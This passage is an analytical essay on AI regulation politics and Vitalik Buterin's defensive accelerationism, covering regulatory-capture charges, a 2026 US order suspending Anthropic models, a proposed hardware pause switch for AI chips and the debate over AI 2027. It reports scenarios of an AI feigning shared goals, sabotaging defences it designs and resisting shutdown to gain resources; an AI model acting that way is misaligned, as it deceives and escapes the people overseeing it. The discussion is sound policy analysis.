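Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a reason nearly opposite to Andreessen's. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A legislator can't satisfy both critics, because regulating small models would make the charge of regulatory capture more accurate and exempting them would leave some of the danger unaddressed.

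OpenAI's later record doesn't look like a steady campaign for barriers either. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and in June 2026 it published a plan for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan gave far more detail on preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess models.

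This fits a less dramatic kind of capture, in which a company accepts regulation if one national authority that it can help shape replaces many unpredictable state ones. It is better evidence of self-interest than Altman's testimony, but Andreessen's firm can't easily complain about it because the firm has also campaigned for federal preemption.

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a US Senate proposal to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years and asked for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists three state laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its strictest requirements apply only to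 companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A company that wanted to keep out small competitors would have tried to get rid of that exemption. Amodei made this point in August 2026 when he replied to critics on X. According to Kahn, he said Anthropic had tried to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending. In the same exchange, Amodei called it "a false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely.

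The arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost $5 million for each model. That adds 50% to the cost of a $10 million model but 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion one, which is the unfairness critics describe. If models that cost less than $100 million are exempt, the extra cost can't exceed 5%. That is a nuisance, but it isn't what stops a startup from competing with OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each.

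Exemptions don't answer every version of the charge. Legislators can lower a threshold later, when the companies above it have more lobbyists than the companies below it. A law also has to specify whether a small business that customizes a large model inherits the original model's computing total. If it does, the business could need the same tests as the lab that trained the model. SB 1047 dealt with this through its $10 million threshold, and a law without a similar provision would burden many small companies.

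The proposals in Amodei's June essay are a particular problem for open weights. He wanted independent testing for models above a compute threshold, a government power to block or reverse their release, and strong security for their weights. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) objects that publishers of open weights mostly can't absorb these costs, and that Amodei doesn't discuss the effect on them. A bigger difficulty may be that a company can't both secure its weights and publish them, and no regulator can reverse their release, so a careful regulator would have reason to treat open models more strictly than closed ones. In August Amodei said that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their risks, but he hasn't explained how a rule about protecting weights would do that.

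It also matters how concentrated AI would become without new rules. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing. Some economists go further and compare AI to the railways, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. They add that a company with more users collects more data, which helps it build a better model and attract more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the comparison in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, critics of regulation have more to worry about, because bad rules could close a market that would otherwise stay competitive. Blocking those rules will not keep the market open if the economists are right.

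### The order of June 2026

The best evidence for the claim about a single switch came on 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei published his proposal to let the government block dangerous models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company that afternoon to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, though its older models stayed available.

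The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. By its account, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier lab could release a new model.

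Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down earlier in the year because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is a reason people might suspect the order was a punishment, though it doesn't prove that it was.

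The suspension was temporary, but it alarmed other governments. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain began to assess how losing access to American frontier models would affect its economy and security. British officials worried that even a short delay could reduce productivity and leave companies more exposed to cyberattacks.

Crypto traders saw the order as good news for the alternatives, and the prices of AI tokens rose. Grayscale, an asset manager that commented on the episode, sells funds that hold several of these tokens, so it profits when investors respond to a shutdown at a closed lab by buying them. The higher prices show that traders expected more interest in decentralized AI, but they aren't evidence that any crypto network could do the work of Fable 5. A network that resells a closed lab's models would lose them in a shutdown too.

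The order is still a strong argument for having some open-weight models. The Commerce Department cannot delete a model from a hospital's own computers in Manchester. Ben Goertzel opposes nationalizing AI companies out of a similar distrust of governments. But this lack of government control is also an argument against open weights if the danger is real. If Fable 5 had been open and the jailbreak serious, officials could have done nothing about it.

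Closed providers can also restrain a government. Anthropic was able to refuse the military's request because it controlled its models, but no company can block the use of a model that the military has already downloaded. If model weights were open, the government would lose its power to cut off access, and companies would lose their power to refuse the government.

The episode supports opponents of AI regulation less than they might like, because the government used its existing export powers. Defeating every AI bill in Congress wouldn't have prevented it. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Amodei's June essay had likewise asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Some opponents of regulation seem to have reached a similar view.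 *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

### The calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026 some people inside the labs wanted more than testing. In July over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Chen (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, published by the crypto news site Brave New Coin, describes the problem they faced. Roughly six organizations can train a frontier model. The head of any one of them may think the technology is approaching a point of no return, but expect that if they stop, the others will carry on less carefully.

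*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Later that month the labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

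On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government could block training as well as releases. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

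David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had argued in August that an AI agency would create long approval queues and hold the United States back against China, and that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

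Sacks's point about custom models is a good reason to write a clear exemption for them. The proposed wait raises a different issue because it delays labs rather than adding to their expenses. If one lab is six months behind Anthropic, it catches up a little while Anthropic waits 75 days, but it has to wait 75 days too when it reaches the same point, and the gap returns to six months. A wait that binds every lab therefore tends to preserve the existing order, which suits the leader, while one that binds only the leader would help its competitors.

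In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down voluntarily, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He saw no need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or to replace product liability with an approval process.

Customers lose something when companies agree to improve their products more slowly, so the worry about a cartel is reasonable. Labs that slowed down independently would avoid this objection, but each would risk falling behind any lab that didn't.

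Sacks's preference for product liability fits badly with the defence of open weights. SB 1047 asked developers to take reasonable care, and its critics said even this would frighten developers who publish open weights. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Anyone who wants liability to replace regulation needs to say whether a similar exemption should cover a company like Meta.

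Some critics of the labs want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject it, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. Both share Andreessen's suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Regulatory capture is a reason to care about who writes the rules, but it supports having no rules only if nobody else could write better ones.

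If the labs are trying to capture the federal government, they have had little success. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

### Are the warnings a pretext?

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. On this view, fear of catastrophe is an excuse for shutting out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable given Anthropic's circumstances. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power to investors.

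But the pretext theory fails to explain why people warn about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to stop building AGI long before anyone could make money from it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Amodei himself worked on AI risks in 2016, years before he helped found Anthropic.

The labs have also delayed some of their own work. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen add that many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. People who had invented the danger for commercial reasons would be unlikely to say this to each other. But a company that is ahead gives up little by waiting a few weeks, so the delays are better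 evidence that the fear is sincere than that it outweighs the wish to win. Whether a worried lab should race ahead, as the strategy called Plan C recommends, is a separate question.

### Money on both sides

The people who make the charge have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI startups that regulation might slow down. It has also raised billions of dollars for crypto funds, and Citation Needed argued in 2023 that investing so heavily in crypto had damaged the firm's reputation. Six days after Andreessen published his essay, Gensyn, an AI startup building a blockchain network for training AI on other people's computers, announced a $43 million investment led by a16z's crypto arm. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models.

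Sacks is also a venture capitalist. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the president on AI. He denied having a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules.

Both sides also spend heavily on elections. In 2024 the crypto industry's campaign group, Fairshake, spent more than $100 million, much of it from a16z and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. In August 2025 a16z and Brockman helped launch a similar group for AI, Leading the Future, with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. a16z says it built its political programme to defend "builders and innovators" against established companies, but it worked with OpenAI's president on this group. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February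 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

Safety advocates can also have a financial interest in regulation. Dan Hendrycks, whose organization sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained from the bill's audits. After critics pointed this out, he gave up his stake and challenged the bill's opponents in venture capital to do the same.

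None of these interests refutes an argument. A $5 million test burdens a small company more than a large one, even if the person saying so invests in small companies, and a model can be dangerous even if its maker profits from the warning. Interests matter more when the public has to take someone's word. Anyone can read a bill and check its thresholds, but only Anthropic and OpenAI can see most of the evidence about their unreleased models. That is a good reason to want inspectors whom the labs neither choose nor pay.

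## Defensive accelerationism: decentralization that takes AI risk seriously

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, and that an authority strong enough to prevent this could become a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Most people in the debate over AI regulation fear one of these dangers and think the other is exaggerated. Buterin hopes defensive accelerationism (d/acc) can reduce the first danger without creating the second, by speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that work without a central authority.

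Buterin proposed defensive accelerationism in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto of the month before. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a popular social media account warning of extinction from AI had shared with approval. Wiblin also suggested a cynical explanation, that Buterin hadn't picked a side. Buterin answered that there is much more to decide than whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and that he could probably do more good by influencing what ambitious people choose to build.

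### Why AI is an exception

Buterin starts from a position close to e/acc. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the world wars appear only as brief dents in the chart, and he thinks even a ten-year delay to technology in general would be enormously harmful. But he explains progress differently from Andreessen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led governments and companies to fund research. In his view, people steered technology toward these results, which the pursuit of profit alone would not have achieved.

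In those cases people noticed the damage and had time to repair it. Buterin doubts that they will get that chance with AI. He puts it in a small class of events, such as humans overtaking other apes, because it may be a new kind of mind rather than just a new tool. Almost any goal would give an AI reason to acquire resources and protect itself, which could bring it into conflict with humans, who use resources and can switch machines off. Nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting people that will hold up in unexpected situations.

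Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI will "literally kill us all". The survey asked about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so the figure for extinction alone should be somewhat lower. His own estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome was about 10% in 2023 and 8% or 9% a year later. He lowered it partly because AI had improved less in the previous year than many people expected, though later progress has weakened that reason.

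Wiblin, whose estimate was similar, called this almost the most inconvenient probability to have. If the risk were one in a thousand, the benefits of AI would clearly justify going ahead, and if it were one in two, continuing would be crazy. At around 10%, reasonable people can disagree about nearly every policy, which helps explain why Buterin looks for measures that would be worth taking either way.

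Buterin also fears that AI will remove the practical limits on tyranny. He quotes a Chinese proverb about the limits of a ruler's reach, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Despots used to need thousands of officials and soldiers, who could be lazy, merciful or disloyal. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar automation would let 500 people, or five, control a country. With robot armies, they would not need soldiers willing to shoot. He told Wiblin that Russia already lets some protests go ahead, identifies the participants from camera footage, and sends police to their homes days or weeks later.

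Buterin also dislikes a milder outcome. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. The humans in them are healthy, rich and safe, but the machines make all the important decisions, so Buterin considers the humans pets.

### The polls on delay and monopoly

In November 2023, Buterin asked his followers on social media whether they would rather let one group monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran the poll on three platforms for each of three possible monopolists: a company, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

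Buterin concluded that licensing schemes meet resistance because people don't want anyone to monopolize something so powerful. He wondered whether a complete ban on extremely advanced AI research, combined with a requirement that all permitted models be open source, might be more popular than letting a few approved companies continue it.

The polls are weak evidence about the public. The samples were small, and people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency network tend to be looking for alternatives to central control. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and technology writer who liked the essay, made this second point in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), published two days after it. The agreement between the nine polls is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks, because much the same sort of person answered all of them.

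The question left out most of the options in the real debate, such as several competing labs under outside inspection, and a ten-year delay is easy to choose when the choice has no consequences for the respondent. But Buterin's followers are also unusually fond of new technology, so one might have expected them to hate a delay, which partly offsets the selection effect. The polls suggest that many people who distrust central control would accept a slowdown if it applied to everyone, which is quite different from what e/acc offers.

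### Four kinds of defence

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" comes from "differential technology development", an idea from effective altruism that people should develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. Buterin sorts defences by whether they protect the physical or the digital world. He then divides physical defences by whether they deal with large or microscopic things, and digital defences by whether everyone can agree who the attacker is.

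- **Large-scale physical defence** keeps people alive when infrastructure fails. Buterin's example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded. He thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he values equipment that works without them more than missile shields.
- **Biological defence** protects people from natural and artificial pandemics. One example is filters that remove viruses from the air in buildings.
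- **Cyber defence** protects computers, money and private data. GrapheneOS, a hardened operating system for phones, makes it more difficult for a hacker to take over the device.
- **Information defence** helps people judge what is true. Community Notes on X attaches corrections to misleading posts, and it selects notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, so one political side can't win by sending more voters.

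The biological part is the most fully developed. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, buildings filter it out, and people are advised to stay home if they test positive. The outbreak dies out even though only 60% of people follow the advice.

This is plausible because the effects of partial measures multiply. Suppose each infected person normally infects four others. If clean air halves that number, it falls to two, and if 60% of infected people then stay home before infecting anyone, it falls to 0.8. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, so the disease dies out without a lockdown. With either measure alone, the number would stay above one and the outbreak would keep growing.

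Nielsen expects it to be very tricky to sort defensive technologies from offensive ones. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A simple test, such as whether a technology can kill people or save them, doesn't work either, since a government could kill people by withholding a vaccine, which nobody would call a weapon. Buterin had anticipated this objection, arguing that the meaning of "freedom" is also imprecise but people can still use the word to choose between policies.

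That reply works for air filters, which are almost impossible to use as weapons. It works less well for some of Buterin's other examples. Ukraine's army has used Starlink to operate drones, including in attacks. Scientists have defended "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as preparation for pandemics, but Buterin thinks this research may have caused Covid. A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. The more active and general a technology is, the harder it is to classify as offensive or defensive, and AGI would be the most general technology of all. The framework is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to fund air filters than for deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model.

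Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering them, and d/acc has no plan for that. Buterin can reasonably say that stronger defences would leave fewer recipes that work, but some might remain, and a movement that wants faster science in most fields will come across some of them sooner.

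### Why easier defence might keep people free

Buterin also favours defence for a political reason. He argues that people who are easily attacked need a strong protector, who tends to stay in charge, while people who can defend themselves can manage with a weak government. He contrasts mountainous Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and holds referendums on major decisions, with the Eurasian steppe, where horsemen could easily conquer their neighbours and one harsh empire followed another.

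Mountains protect whoever lives behind them, not only free societies. Afghanistan is also very hard to conquer, but that has not made it free. Buterin acknowledges in the same essay that local bullies can flourish when a distant ruler is weak. Easy defence probably makes free government more stable where it already exists, but his examples suggest a larger claim.

Buterin bases a second argument on his experience with Gitcoin, a platform where Ethereum users help decide which projects receive grants. After users complained that some Twitter influencers were getting large sums, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's grant. Gitcoin tried this, and many people hated it. He concluded that decentralized groups are fairly good at rewarding what they like but bad at punishing what they don't. Mobs punish unjustly, so even democratic organizations usually leave punishment to a small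 board.

Defensive technology reduces a society's need to punish or restrict people. If computers are secure, the police don't have to chase every hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to force people to stay at home. This gives d/acc a real connection between safety and decentralization that many crypto-AI projects lack.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin uses the same reasoning to explain what goes wrong when a movement drops part of the programme. Decentralized technology without defence may stop one dictator, but it leaves people exposed to constant attacks until somebody offers to protect them in return for obedience. He makes this criticism of much of the enthusiasm for "decentralized AI". Defence without decentralization could lead to something like the "freedom tag", a device in a philosophical thought experiment that everyone must wear so machines can watch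 and listen to them. If people simply try to stop technology, whoever cheats most will get ahead.

### The small part for blockchains

In Buterin's framework, blockchains belong mostly to cyber defence, and he says that much of d/acc has little to do with them. Although he co-founded Ethereum, he doesn't propose putting AI on a blockchain.

Cryptocurrency lets people keep and send money without a bank that might close their account. It also lets a website ask anonymous visitors for a small deposit, which makes spam expensive. Buterin also considers cryptocurrency a useful test of computer security. Anyone who could break into the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money has not been stolen in over a decade.

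The cryptography that blockchain developers have improved is probably more important than the blockchains themselves. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a person could use a digital passport to prove they are a citizen without revealing which one. A website could use such proofs to exclude bots, or limit everyone to one vote, without collecting names. Thousands of people have used an app called Zupass this way to prove they had tickets to an Ethereum conference.

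Buterin also acknowledges that voting with tokens gives wealthy holders too much influence. Ethereum users once measured opinion on disputed changes with Carbonvote, a tool that weighted each vote by how much of the currency the voter held, and a few wealthy holders dominated the results. He would also count other evidence of membership, such as attending events or working on the software, so that money counted for less.

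### Merging with the machines

None of this would stop a superintelligent AI that somebody had already built. Buterin is unhappy with two common plans for superintelligence. One is to build it in a single international project, which he thinks would become a small world government that few people would trust. The other is to have many AIs keep one another in check, but he fears that the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead before anyone restored the balance. Even on Ethereum, where developers have spent years trying to prevent any one program from dominating the network, it took deliberate effort to reduce the share of the leading program, Prysm, from over 70% to under 45%.

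He therefore suggests that people gradually merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a person involved at every step, such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would make the exchange much faster. Eventually people might copy their minds onto computers. He wants an open-source movement to lead this work, since few people would want Microsoft or Huawei to own the software that reads their thoughts.

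Buterin's own reasoning creates a problem for this plan to merge humans with machines. He argues that humans could not stay in charge of superintelligent machines because, in a competitive world, societies that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. For the same reason, a machine that doesn't have to wait for a human brain should outperform a merged human, at least until the human part runs as fast as the rest. Nielsen is pessimistic because he expects technology inside people's heads to give its makers the same power that browser developers have over him. He could in principle rewrite his open-source browser, but in practice he accepts what its developers give him. Wiblin also suspected that merging was a vain hope.

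### Liability, including for those who get hacked

The criticism that Buterin found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to fit every building with filters, and somebody has to slow down the dangerous work. He had told Wiblin that he gave some probability to AI arriving in five years, some to 50 and some to 500, and wanted work that suited each case. In *d/acc* he considered what regulation he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

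He began by criticizing existing proposals. He objected that California's SB 1047 relied on the cost of training, which was already becoming a poor measure of danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million (a figure that covers only the final training run), and newer models did more of their computing when answering questions. He had not considered the bill a threat to open source, because its cost thresholds exempted nearly every open model. He also thought that armies were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armies from safety rules.

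His first proposal was legal liability. He preferred to hold users liable where possible, because they decide what an AI does. This would encourage companies to sell AIs that respond closely to their users rather than ones that act on their own. But many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for companies that run AI services and for the developers of models. He called this a "tax" on control. People who control what they build would have to use some of that control for the public's benefit, and giving up control would reduce that obligation.

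This is more favorable to open weights than SB 1047 was, but a company that discovers its model is dangerous could reduce its legal duties by publishing the weights, just when someone most needs to control the model. Buterin thought this problem was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed.

His most original suggestion was to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A university that ignored security updates might have to pay if an AI used its computers to attack a power grid. This would give every owner of a server or a biology lab a reason to secure it, and insurers a reason to check, though it seems harsh on owners who are also victims of the hack. It would also cover attacks by foreign armies, whose AI developers no court could punish. The proposal fits d/acc well because a broad legal rule would get defences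 funded without an agency having to choose them.

### A pause button for AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. The mechanism would work like this:

1. Manufacturers add a small security chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to laptops or phones.
2. Every week, the security chip checks for fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies. At least one of them must have no military ties.
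3. If all three signatures are there, the hardware runs for another week. If any is missing, it stops.
4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so nobody can authorize one machine without authorizing all of them.

Any one of the three bodies could therefore start a pause by refusing to sign, and the pause would last until it agreed to sign. Buterin does not say which bodies he would choose. He imagines them acting if near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophic damage.

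A cut of this size would cause a significant but limited delay. If the computing power available for AI grows fourfold every year, a 90% cut would set the world back about 20 months and a 99% cut about 40. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacency. He doesn't think the pause could last, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. People would have to spend the pause building the cyber, biological and information defences that d/acc recommends.

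One objection is that giving three organizations a switch for most of the world's AI is the kind of central control Buterin warns about. He answers that they could only shut off everyone at once, including armies, so they could not target an enemy or exempt an ally. He also argues that having to go online every week would be inconvenient enough to discourage governments from extending the system to personal computers.

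Buterin's switch is a good answer to the fear of favouritism because nobody could use it to single out one company or choose which customers lose access. The US government did both in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from Fable 5. Buterin also prefers the switch to a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win the AI race and then force China to accept limits.

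It is a weaker answer to the fear of blackmail. The more hospitals, banks and factories depend on AI, the more a body could demand in return for its weekly signature. Requiring all three signatures increases this risk because any one body can force a pause. If each body independently had a 5% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such refusal would be about 14%. Requiring two refusals for a pause would reduce that to under 1%, but would also make it easier to miss a real emergency. If each body had an even chance of recognizing one, at least one would do so 87.5% of the time, and at least two only half the time. Buterin's rule accepts more unjustified pauses to reduce the danger of acting too late.

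The plan also has practical gaps. The security chip would not affect AI hardware that companies have already bought, and a government that makes its own AI hardware could secretly leave the security chip out. Buterin expects random inspections to catch cheating, but they would have to include military sites, which would require a kind of international agreement that the great powers have seldom accepted. The plan is a form of central control, although far narrower than a world AI agency, and anyone who rejects it on principle has to explain what else could stop a dangerous system in time.

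### The reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. In its darker ending, a leading American lab races against China and builds an AI that only pretends to share human goals. The AI wins the trust of the company and the government, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

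Buterin expected AI to take longer than *AI 2027* predicts, but in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he accepted its timetable for the sake of argument and disputed its ending. In that scenario, by 2029 medicine can cure cancer and even ageing, and people can upload their minds, yet humanity has hardly improved its defences. Buterin asked what would happen if humanity and the AI both had the new technology.

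He argued that none of the three main weapons an AI might use (biology, hacking and persuasion) would guarantee victory. By 2030 people might have air filters and virus detectors everywhere, and perhaps wearable devices that make and inject treatments on the spot. Slow governments would be less of an obstacle than today. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He thought a biological war would still be terrible but was unlikely to wipe out humanity cleanly.

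On policy, he concluded that people need AIs that run on their own machines and are loyal to them, and that hostility to open source becomes riskier because it leaves defenders with less. He argued that societies should "armor the sheep" more than they "hunt down all the wolves", since a hostile AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He also thought it dangerous to assume that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is good.

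In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) shared the worry about a single dominant AI, agreed with the point about open source, and thought that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario. But he objected that if the best AIs are all hostile and people trust them, those AIs will design the defensive filters and sensors, and they can quietly do a bad job on whatever would get in their way. An honest rival six months behind might be too late. He added that societies can't always protect potential victims directly. They deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all the time.

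In the replies to Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defence keeps pace with attack, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging them. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take off, partly defended Buterin, arguing that a six-month lag need not be fatal because new physical infrastructure takes years to build. To catch a dishonest AI, he suggested asking it for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for their own 50, and treating any excellent idea that the AI left out as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, since a company's staff can always find an innocent reason why its AI had different priorities.

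The disagreement is mostly about whether there will be a second AI that is both strong and trustworthy. Buterin's defences could limit the harm to a disaster rather than extinction if there is one, but most of those he describes for 2030 will never work as he hopes if there isn't. The simplest defences are therefore the most valuable, because people can install air filters and fix software now, before they have to trust an AI to do it for them. Defence alone may still not be enough, because an AI much more intelligent than its opponents would look for a weapon that isn't on Buterin's list.

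### What people have built and funded

Some of the best examples of d/acc predate the term. In 2021 Buterin received a huge windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, and the money helped create two organizations. CryptoRelief responded to the Covid crisis in India and later supported medical research there. Balvi funds projects against airborne disease and requires them to be open source. It has supported research on ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, cheap air-quality monitors, the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which looks for early signs of epidemics in public data.

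In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a programme that helps people start companies, began a course called "def/acc" for founders working on defensive technology. It paid their living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company, then helped them raise money for another 12 weeks. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. A startup could presumably qualify for the course with a closed, centralized product. Investors seem to find the defensive part of Buterin's idea easier to support than the decentralized part.

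The first major gathering was a one-day summit in November 2024 at Devcon, Ethereum's main conference. Speakers covered biology, computer security, public debate, brain technology, decentralized AI and physical resilience. The summit ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024), in which Buterin spoke with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Buterin was pleased that people from different fields took an interest in one another's work. He has kept looking for ways to describe their common theme, and in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them cooperate without taking away their freedom.

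Funding is the main constraint. Clean air protects everyone in a building, including those who don't pay for it, so companies earn less from providing it than it is worth. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and asks how d/acc would change markets so that safety is profitable. The 2023 essay doesn't address this question, but the 2025 essay partially does by proposing to develop better ways of funding things that benefit everyone.

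One of these is quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses to share out donations from a central pool. The organizers add up the square roots of all the contributions to a project and square the result:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the formula yields $10,000, whereas a single gift of $100 yields $100. The organizers then scale every project's total to fit the money they have. Broad support therefore counts for much more than a single rich donor. But projects have to campaign for attention, and obscure software that everyone else's work depends on may get nothing.

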